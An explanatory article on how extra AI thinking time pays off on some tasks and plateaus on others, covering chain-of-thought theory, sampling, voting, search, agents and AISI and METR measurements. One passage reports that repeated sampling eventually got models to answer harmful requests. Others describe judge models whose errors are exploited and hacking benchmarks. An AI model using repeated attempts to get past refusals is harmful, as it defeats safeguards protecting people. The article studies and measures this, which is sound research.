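# Which kinds of problems reward extra AI thinking time and which plateau

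## What it means to give an AI more time to think

Thinking time, which researchers usually call test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses while it works on a task. It is separate from the computation developers use to train the model. A user can give the same model more thinking time by letting it reason at greater length, running it many times on the same task, or having it search through possible solutions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these methods from those that alter the model's internal state during use. Extra thinking time typically leaves no lasting change in the model.

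A budget is the most thinking time a model may use on one task. Researchers count it in dollars or in tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a model announcement from the AI developer Anthropic, gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so 50,000 tokens of reasoning cost $2.

On some tasks, results keep improving as the token budget grows a hundredfold. On others they level off almost immediately, and on a few they get worse. Explaining the difference requires understanding what a model does with the extra tokens.

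### What a model does at each token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) describes a model that turns each input token into a list of numbers, adds information about the token's position, and passes the lists through a fixed stack of processing blocks. In each block, an attention step lets every position draw on earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result. After the last block, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the whole stack again for the next token.

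In one pass, a model can do an enormous number of operations in parallel, but the height of its stack of blocks limits how many it can do in sequence, because each block uses the output of the block below. If the first token the model writes has to be the answer, the whole calculation must fit into that one pass, however hard the question is.

Models can get past this limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, so the calculation can continue from the last pass's result. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument exact. The network's depth caps the number of sequential steps a transformer can perform on its own, but writing T intermediate tokens raises the possible number to T. The proof breaks a calculation down into simple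 logic gates. The transformer computes one gate per token and writes down the result, then looks it up when a later gate needs it.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks, including one that required working out the combined effect of a long series of shuffles of five objects, where each shuffle acts on the result of the one before. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. When the models wrote out the partial results, they solved the task well even with few layers. To test whether the worked steps had helped simply by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained a comparison group on the same partial results but did not let the models write them down and build on them. That group did much worse on the shuffling task but reasonably well on sums modulo 7, a task that splits into parts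 a model can handle at the same time.

The number of steps and their content both matter. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds real power on sequential problems. In a 2022 experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, a model replaced its reasoning with a row of dots, which carried no partial result forward, and did no better than when it answered directly. Models can also take extra sequential steps without producing text, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) covers designs that do this by looping the model's internal numbers.

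The theorems concern what a transformer could compute with suitable internal settings. They do not guarantee that training will find those settings, so a model may have enough steps for a long calculation and still be unable to do it.

### Serial and parallel thinking

An AI can use its thinking budget for one long attempt, which is serial thinking, or for many separate attempts, which is parallel thinking. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many of the blanks can be filled independently, so several helpers can work on them at the same time. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to make the deductions in order. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as a single hard one, but extra helpers save time only on the easy ones.

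Liu and colleagues argue that mathematical questions, physical simulation and sequential decisions generally require steps that depend on the results of earlier ones. Their claim is about the worst case, so a parallel shortcut may still work for most instances that people meet in practice. They also note that for some very hard classes of problem, the obstacle is the total amount of computation, whether the steps run in sequence or in parallel.

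### Ways to spend a budget

A small scheduling puzzle shows how the main methods differ. A conference organiser has to put five speakers, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eli, into five consecutive slots, under these rules:

- Chloe cannot go first.
- Dev speaks immediately after Chloe.
- Eli arrives late and cannot take either of the first two slots.
- Ben speaks later than both Ana and Eli.

There are 120 possible orders, and only one obeys every rule: Ana, Chloe, Dev, Eli, Ben.

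The simplest way to use a budget is to write a longer chain of reasoning. A model that has to answer at once might produce Chloe, Dev, Ana, Eli, Ben, which looks sensible and breaks only the rule about Chloe. A model that can write out its reasoning can fill one slot at a time. Ana must go first, because the rules exclude everyone else. Then only Chloe can go second, Dev must follow Chloe, and Eli must come before Ben. Each deduction uses the one before. Reasoning models are language models trained to write chains like this, often very long ones, before they answer.

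Critique and revision also work on a single answer. The model drafts a schedule, looks for faults and repairs them. If the draft is Ana, Eli, Chloe, Dev, Ben, the model may notice that Eli is in the second slot and move Eli to the fourth, which solves the puzzle. The weakness is that the model has no rival attempt to fall back on, so it has to recover from an early misconception through its own revision (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*). If it has misread the second rule and thinks Dev speaks immediately *before* Chloe, then Ana, Dev, Chloe, Eli, Ben will pass every review until the model rereads the rule.

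Parallel thinking avoids some of this by starting each attempt from scratch. If a model solves the puzzle in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent, then ten runs have a 65% chance of including the right schedule and fifty runs have a 99.5% chance. A checker still has to pick out the right schedule. A checker is anything that judges whether an attempt is right, such as a test suite, another model or a person. For this puzzle, a few lines of code are enough, and they will never accept a wrong schedule.

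Where no such code exists, a common substitute is a vote, in which the system returns the most frequent answer. This is harder for the model than producing the right answer once, because the right answer has to be the most common one. If one run in ten gives the right schedule and two in ten make the same mistake, more runs only make the vote more likely to pick the mistake. Another substitute is a judge, usually a second model that scores each attempt. Hariri and colleagues note that such judges tend to be biased by an answer's length and position. Choosing the top score from a larger pool can also favor attempts that benefit from the judge's errors, so results may get worse as the number of attempts rises.

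Tree search scores solutions before they are complete. The system extends several partial answers, drops the ones that score poorly and uses the rest of its budget on the promising ones. In the puzzle, four of the five possible opening speakers break a rule straight away, so five quick checks eliminate 96 of the 120 orders. This works because a bad start is visible early. If the organiser cared only about how the audience felt at the end of the day, a half-finished schedule would be very hard to score.

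An agent can also act outside its own text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. A language-model agent consists of the model and a harness, the program that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and feeds the results back in a loop. Given the scheduling puzzle, an agent might write and run a short program that tries all 120 orders, then copy out the answer. It might also look up Eli's train and find that the train now arrives an hour earlier, which the agent could not have learned by reasoning about the four rules.

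Real systems combine these methods. Hariri and colleagues describe tree search with a final vote or judge as the most common hybrid. Agents can also work as a team, exploring in parallel while each reasons at length.

### From game programs to teams of agents

Game programs were the first to show that extra computation at the moment of decision could improve results. Chess programs chose moves by looking ahead through millions of positions, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Language models first benefited through changes to the prompt. In 2021 and 2022 several groups found that intermediate steps improved accuracy, and one of them got the effect just by adding the words "let's think step by step". OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to reason in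 steps. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes reinforcement learning that taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, described o1 as step-by-step thinking applied in both training and use, while an interview page from the investor Sequoia Capital linked it to the methods behind AlphaGo. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained in a similar way, followed in 2025.

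By late 2026, thinking time had become an ordinary setting. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for software developers, lists five levels from "low" to "max". These influence how much the model thinks and how many tools it calls, but do not set an exact number of tokens. OpenAI's models have a similar control. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* lists three levels for o1 and a wider range, from "none" to "max", for GPT-5.6 and later models.

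The largest budgets now go to teams of agents. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens, and checked it with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step of a proof. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) later reported reproducing the formal proof with 1,000 agents, and Anthropic says its new model needed 30 hours. Because the model also changed, the speedup can't be attributed to the larger team alone.

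OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a still larger effort, to determine whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once and used roughly 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours. OpenAI asked some groups for a proof and others for a disproof, and later passed the most useful ideas between groups. At the price of Fable 5.2, that much output would cost about $5.2 million, compared with $240,000 for the September proof of Fermat's theorem.

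### The same budget, different results

The results OpenAI published with o1 show that extra attempts can help much more on some tests than on others. On AIME, a 15-question exam for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, voting among 64 attempts raised the score from 77.3% to 78.0%. The early version, o1-preview, gained more from voting on both tests, 12 points on AIME and 5 on GPQA, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. But both models gained more on AIME than on GPQA.

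Two years later, the advice to paying customers follows the same pattern. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at "high", the middle of five levels, because it already provides most of the gain in capability. Above that, the gains vary by task, and "max" is often only slightly better than the level below it.

Small changes to the scheduling puzzle may help explain why the same extra thinking time can greatly improve results on one problem and do nothing on another. The original rules contain everything a solver needs, and anyone can confirm the answer in seconds. If the organiser asks which speaker is most likely to cancel, the rules contain almost nothing relevant, and a thousand more attempts would not supply the missing information. If the organiser asks for the order that the audience will enjoy most, the model can produce many plausible schedules, but nobody can tell which is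 best until the conference is over.

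## How returns to thinking time are measured and what counts as a plateau

A returns curve shows how a model's score changes with its thinking budget. To draw one, researchers run the model on one or more tasks and record its score at each budget. They usually put the budget on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width. A plateau is a stretch of the curve where a tenfold larger budget raises the score little or not at all.

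Most published test results give only one point on the curve of score against budget. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared the available metrics in 2026 and judged that one score is enough when the curve flattens at a fairly small budget. If the curve is still rising, the score partly reflects where the testers stopped. Testers can instead report the score at which the curve becomes nearly flat, the budget needed to reach a chosen score, or the slope. None of these always works. A curve that never flattens has no plateau score, and if a model never reaches the chosen score, there is no finite budget to report. In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed evaluating models with whole curves, partly because single numbers can hide trends that matter for safety.

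### Common shapes

Many curves are roughly log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in budget adds about the same number of points. A model that gains 10 points per tenfold increase might score 40% with 10,000 tokens, 50% with 100,000, 60% with a million and 70% with 10 million. The first ten-point gain takes 90,000 extra tokens and the last takes 9 million. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports this pattern in hacking tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A log-linear rise in percentage points cannot continue indefinitely, because scores cannot exceed 100%.

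Under a power law, each tenfold increase in the budget multiplies the score by the same factor. If the score is proportional to the budget raised to the power 0.3, ten times the budget about doubles the score. A power law suits quantities with no fixed maximum, such as how many times faster a program runs. METR notes that economists use it to describe the returns to human research effort.

A curve is flat where extra budget changes nothing. A single curve may stay at zero until the budget is large enough to finish even one task, then climb, then flatten. The choice of test can also make a curve flat. Hariri and colleagues point out that a model gains little from extra computation on tasks it already solves, and rarely reaches a right answer on tasks that are far too hard.

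### How the scale changes the verdict

Suppose a tenfold larger thinking budget raises a model's accuracy from 95% to 99.5%. The model now makes one error in 200 answers instead of one in 20, a 90% reduction. On a chart of accuracy from 0 to 100%, however, this looks like a plateau because the gain is only 4.5 percentage points.

Researchers who care about errors can plot −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. They call this the number of nines of reliability, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Going from 95% to 99.5% raises it from 1.3 to 2.3, while going from 40% to 50%, a larger gain in percentage points, raises it by less than 0.1.

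*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of scale matters. The paper is mainly about the computation developers spend on training, but its reasoning also applies to thinking time. If a developer who spends heavily and one who spends modestly both keep improving, their scores on any scale with a ceiling must eventually converge. The number of nines in a model's accuracy (two for 99%, three for 99.9%) has no ceiling, so the gap on that scale can last. The right scale depends on what the user needs. The paper compares an engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours, and gains nothing more once the agent is fully accurate over those hours, with an engineer who wants the agent to work unsupervised for as long as possible. Small error rates matter a great deal to the second engineer. If a job has 100 steps and every step must be right, a model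 that gets 95% of steps right finishes the job 0.6% of the time, and one that gets 99.5% right finishes it 61% of the time.

However, measuring this improvement takes a large test. On 100 questions, 95% accuracy means five wrong answers and 99.5% means one or none, so a couple of faulty questions could hide the difference.

For open-ended tasks with no maximum score, *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) uses rankings instead. One example is a puzzle about packing 26 circles into a square, scored by the sum of the radii. Raising the score from 1 to 2 is trivial, while raising it from 2.634 to 2.635 set a record. The paper therefore counts only which of two solutions is better and converts the wins into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

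On this scale, the gain from making more independent attempts can be proved exactly. Suppose one group has ten attempts by a model and another has one, all drawn from the same source. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the larger group wins with odds of ten to one, which corresponds to a 400-point lead. Making ten times as many attempts therefore always gains 400 points. Liu and colleagues tested four agents on 14 problems with up to 100 million tokens. At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. In the pooled results, all four were gaining less than that by the largest budgets, though their solutions were still improving.

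Rankings have the opposite weakness to percentage points, because a curve can keep rising steadily after the improvements have become too small to matter. A tenfold increase in independent attempts adds 400 points even if the solutions improve only in the sixth decimal place.

### Larger tasks and more thinking per task

Models now use far more tokens per task than they did in 2024, partly because people give them bigger tasks and partly because they think more about tasks of the same size. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for the second cause, measured as a rise in the model's cost relative to what a person would cost for the same task. For example, an agent that uses a million tokens on a one-hour job and 10 million on a ten-hour job is working at the same rate, but using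 10 million on the one-hour job would be inference scaling.

Greenblatt expects each model's costs to rise roughly in proportion to task length at first, as they do for people, and then much faster. Beyond that point, extra computation may still be useful over a wide range of task lengths if answers are easy to check, with perhaps eight times the computation needed for each doubling of length. Greenblatt's charts use invented data to illustrate the expected shape. Toby Ord, who reads the cost trends less favourably, uses "sweet spot" for the point where a model costs the fewest dollars per hour of equivalent human work. Up to that point, the length of task a model can manage grows faster than the cost.

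The distinction affects how to read a curve for a whole set of tasks. Suppose four tasks need 10,000, 100,000, a million and 10 million tokens, and none gains anything from a larger budget than it needs. The average score still rises by 25 points with every tenfold increase in budget, which makes the curve log-linear. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that real curves rise so smoothly partly because each larger budget lets the model finish another group of longer tasks.

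AISI's evidence comes from 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. For each task, the researchers found the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any agent, and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. Tokens rose roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs between five and ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These are rough guides at best, because they rise much faster than the fitted relationship, under which an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

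Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, looked for a similar relationship in mathematics to test a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that a machine's search time grows faster than a person's as problems get harder. They used 50 problems from an online puzzle site and measured difficulty by the five fastest human solvers. For each model, they divided all the tokens it spent on a problem, including those in failed attempts, by its number of correct answers. Tokens per correct answer rose more slowly than human time for 20 of 25 model set-ups. For GPT-5.4 the exponent was 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times as long took about 4.4 times as many tokens per correct answer.

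That result covers only problems that a model solved at least half the time. It doesn't show what happens on problems near the limit of the model's ability, where Gowers's proposal would matter most.

### The AI Security Institute study

The broadest comparison of returns curves so far comes from McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The AISI team ran six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. It used five tests, each with a cap on tokens per run:

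- TerminalBench, 86 tasks that an agent carries out on a computer's command line, with a cap of 10 million tokens
- SWE-Bench Pro, 100 software engineering tasks, with a cap of 30 million
- FrontierMath, 12 expert-level mathematics problems, with a cap of 10 million
- HealthBench Hard, 100 medical conversations that a model grades against doctors' criteria, with a cap of 10 million
- Humanity's Last Exam, 100 expert questions from many disciplines, without the multiple-choice ones, with a cap of 5 million

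The researchers added earlier results from two hacking tests, with ten models on the first and five on the second. The first is a set of 71 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must break into a system and find a hidden string, with a cap of 50 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with a cap of 100 million tokens. All these totals include the text a model reads as well as what it writes. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so 10 million total tokens contain far less than 10 million tokens of new reasoning.

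Each model attempted every task in the five main tests ten times, five with feedback and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, and after each one it was invited to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. Without feedback, the model saw only a confirmation that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it learned whether the answer was right, and the run stopped at the first right one. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the feedback was the number of points the answer earned. Runs also stopped when a second model judged that at least three answers in a row meant the same thing.

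McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a curve had reached a plateau by the gain from the last doubling of the budget. They subtracted the score at half the cap from the score at the cap, then divided by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) to get the gain per tenfold increase in budget. They counted a gain per tenfold increase below one percentage point as a plateau, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

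They also measured how much each model gained beyond the budgets other testers normally use. The table gives these gains, averaged over models and both feedback conditions. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget it covers.

| Test | Usual budget to cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
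| Humanity's Last Exam | 64K to 5M | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16K to 10M | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The last column suggests that TerminalBench scores still have room to rise above the usual budget, although McFadyen and colleagues group it with SWE-Bench Pro as a test with little left to gain. The TerminalBench comparison covers a budget increase of only 37%, so a gain of 1.3 points is a steep slope. TerminalBench also doesn't count as a plateau under the plateau rule, since all six models were still improving at the cap. SWE-Bench Pro is almost exactly on the plateau line, with little pattern in which models plateaued and which kept improving.

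HealthBench shows the clearest plateau: all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues list several possible reasons, including missing medical knowledge, a grader that can't detect further improvement, and a set-up that doesn't suit the task.

On Humanity's Last Exam, no model's score flattened before 64,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores flattened earlier, while the later models mostly kept improving. Gains varied widely between models on both tests, with a spread of 10 or 11 points around each average.

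The hacking tests showed the most room for further gains. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Two of the five models plateaued there, probably for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

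The token budget also affects estimates of a model's capability. AISI measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this length from about two hours to about 14. The trend in task length across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

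### Repeated answers and parallel attempts

McFadyen and colleagues also separated the effect of extra answers from that of extra tokens. Between a model's first submission and its best one, scores rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. So scores on two tests that look flat above their usual budgets still improve with a second or third try. Many published evaluations allow only one submission and therefore miss this gain, even when their token budget is large enough.

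On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. The model can use that feedback to rule out wrong guesses, but outside a test there may be nobody who can provide it. Feedback made less difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where later submissions added 16 points with it and 13 without, and its effect on the other three tests was not statistically significant.

The researchers then compared serial and parallel thinking at the same total token budget. They either gave all the tokens to one run or split them equally among ten shorter runs, and counted a task as solved if any run produced a right answer. The share of tasks solved this way, called coverage, does not account for the difficulty of choosing the right answer from among the attempts.

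| Test | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23K |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219K |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5M to 10M |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9M to 10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23M to 30M |

On the two question-and-answer tests, a short run can produce a complete answer, so fresh starts help early. The other three tests require an agent to build something over many steps, and ten runs with a tenth of the budget each may all stop before they make useful progress. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten runs than with one.

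Some of the 28-point gain on HealthBench may be noise in the grading. For this comparison, the researchers turned HealthBench's continuous score into a pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0.38 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. When they checked the grading model against two stronger ones, its errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24. The paper argues that these errors cancel out because they go up about as often as down. Errors do cancel in an average, but here a task counts as solved if *any* of ten runs passes, so one inflated grade can be enough, and low grades on other runs don't offset it. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, an answer that deserved 0.30 would pass about 37% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would almost always pass. The errors cluster on particular tasks, which weakens this effect.

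Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem. Its grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

### Two accounts of the same software tests

The results for software in AISI's post and the paper seem to conflict. In the post, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. In the paper, raising budgets above their usual levels produced gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points.

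Most of the difference comes from where the measurements start. Published evaluations of these tests limit time or the number of steps, so McFadyen and colleagues converted those limits into tokens. The conversion gave ranges of about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 0.5 million to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, and they measured gains from the top of each range. The post starts at 1 million tokens, near the bottom of both ranges, so it includes the steep part of the curve.

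The lower starting point is arguably fairer for TerminalBench, because the 7.3 million figure corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, while the median limit on the benchmark's tasks is 15 minutes.

The post and the paper probably also use different units. The post reports a gain of about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks, including Humanity's Last Exam up to 5 million tokens. In the paper, the average gain on that exam from 64,000 to 5 million tokens is 11.9 percentage points. These curves can't fall, so the gain from 1 million to 5 million tokens can't be larger than that. The post's percentages therefore make sense only as relative increases, unless they come from different data. Models finished at about 66% on the two software tests, so a relative increase of 25% would be about 13 points.

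### What a flat or rising curve can hide

The AISI curves score each run by its best submission so far, even if the model later replaces it with a worse one. Such a curve can never fall, so it can't show that extra thinking made answers worse. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last submission instead, solve rates dropped on most tests. They dropped most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then moved away from it. Solve rates on SWE-Bench Pro didn't change, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

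Some of the plateau classifications depend on very few successes. FrontierMath has 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two extra problems. With five runs per problem in each condition, each curve is based on 60 runs. One new success during the last doubling raises the slope by 5.5 points per tenfold increase, enough to turn a plateau into a rising curve. SWE-Bench Pro has 500 runs per curve, so the same change takes two new successes. This may be why, on SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.5 counted as still improving only without feedback, and Opus 4.6 only with it.

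A large token limit also doesn't mean that a model used all of it. Without feedback, every HealthBench run stopped before reaching its limit of 10 million tokens because the model kept giving the same answer. The flat curve reflects models that stopped producing new answers under this particular prompt, so it doesn't show what 10 million tokens of productive work on a medical question would achieve.

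The harness that runs the model can also create a plateau. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks, comparing several ways of using the same token budget. As the budget rose from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, reasoning alone improved from 60% to 73%, while a loop that let the model revise its code using feedback improved from 58% to 93%. At 20,000 tokens, the versions with feedback reached about 98% or more, while reasoning alone and repeated sampling had levelled off well below that. A test of only those two methods would have placed the limit too low. The results also depended on how the experiment divided the budget, since a more generous division raised reasoning alone to 87%.

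Testers can check a suspected plateau by raising the token cap. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the curve for Opus 4.5 did not clearly level off, so METR repeated the measurement with four times the budget, 32 million tokens. The estimate of the model's ability barely changed. METR had drawn the original curve by counting every run still unfinished at each budget as a failure. This method can distort the curve, because an agent running out of tokens may hurry to submit whatever it has, which produces a sudden rise near the cap, wherever that cap is set.

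METR warns that an agent's score partway through a long run may differ from its score in a run with a smaller budget from the start. An agent told it has a week may spend the first day preparing, and so score lower at the end of that day than an agent told it has only one day.

Separate runs at every budget would avoid this, but they cost more. At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, a hacking run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A reliable curve needs many tasks with several runs of each. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some evaluations of the newest models required hundreds of millions of tokens. The budget at which a test becomes uninformative also keeps changing. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found a plateau among the models of every release period it examined, but the largest useful budget grew over time.

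## Producing a right answer and recognising it

When a system makes several attempts at a problem, it succeeds only if at least one attempt is right and it submits a right one. Its final accuracy is therefore a product:

final accuracy = coverage × chance of selecting a right attempt when there is one

If a model produces at least one right attempt on 80% of tasks, and the system picks a right one on three quarters of those tasks, the system scores 60%. More attempts can never lower coverage, the share of tasks with at least one right attempt, but they can make selection worse because they also bring more wrong answers for the system to reject.

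### Coverage on a single problem

Suppose a model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage on this problem is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, coverage is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100, 95% after 300 and over 99.9% after 1,000. Most of the rise therefore comes in the first 300 attempts.

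On a whole test, by contrast, coverage often climbs slowly and steadily over several tenfold increases in the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace this to the test's mix of easy and hard problems. The table shows an invented test whose problems are split equally among four success rates.

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | Whole test |
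|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Each group goes from mostly unsolved to mostly solved within one or two tenfold increases. The average climbs steadily, by about 25 points per tenfold increase after the first, as it does in a test that mixes short and long tasks.

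Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version under mild technical conditions. For a large number of attempts k, the unsolved share of a test shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) exactly when the number of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near p = 0. A small b means that many problems are very hard. Ten times as many attempts halve the unsolved share when b = 0.3 and cut it to a tenth when b = 1.

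The researchers checked this on small open models attempting 128 mathematics problems, and on attempts to get leading models to answer 159 harmful requests. The chance of failure on each item fell exponentially with repeated attempts, while most of the averages across items followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception on the harmful requests. It eventually answered every one, so no very hard items slowed the average, and its curve rose faster than any power law.

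The mix also makes a model's average success rate a poor guide to its coverage. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Iyengar describes a Llama model that solves competition mathematics problems in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), Roberts, Cho and colleagues show that assuming equal difficulty always overestimates coverage. Extra attempts are largely wasted on problems the model already solves, and they can't make up for the ones it hardly ever solves.

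### When the chance of success is zero

If a model has no chance of solving a problem in a single attempt (p = 0), its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts (coverage) is also zero, however large k is. This is a true plateau, and only a different model, method or source of information can end it.

It is hard to tell in practice whether p is zero or just very small. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave the Pythia models, a family of small open models, 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of competitive programming tasks, and none of the models solved any. Zero successes in 10,000 independent attempts is good evidence that p is below about 0.0003, but it can't show that p is zero. Another small model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of the same problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. For most purposes the distinction hardly matters, because results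 on a problem with p = 10⁻¹² will plateau at any budget that anyone will pay for.

Switching between models helps less than their average scores suggest, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar studied two models whose success rates on individual mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing their attempts would have added 5 points if their failures had been independent, but it added only 1.6. In another test, 26 of 500 software problems were not solved by any of the 175 systems that developers had submitted.

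### What repeated sampling showed in 2024

Brown and colleagues argued for using computation on repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. With five attempts, the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one, at less than a third of the cost.

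The results were very different without tests to run. On competition mathematics, coverage for a Llama model rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. The researchers tried to pick the right answer by a vote, a learned score, and a vote weighted by that score. Over the same hundredfold increase in attempts, the largest gain in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

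Lucky guesses could inflate coverage on questions with short answers, so the researchers read 105 pieces of reasoning that led to right answers on an easier mathematics test. Over 90% were sound, which suggests the attempts contained information a better checker could have used.

For the software result, the same tests both determined whether any of the 250 attempts had succeeded and produced the final score. A faulty program that passed them would have counted as a success, so the 56% is an upper limit on what a user would get.

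### The limit set by false acceptances

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a system keeps making attempts until the checker accepts one. The checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- It is right, and the checker accepts it, with probability p.
- It is wrong, and the checker accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f.
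- The checker rejects it, and the system tries again from the same position as before.

Rejections change nothing except the cost, so the first accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The formula does not include the number of attempts. With p = 0.01, the limit is about 17% if f = 0.05 and 99% if f = 0.0001. The next table compares these two checkers at fixed budgets and counts cases where the checker accepts nothing as failures.

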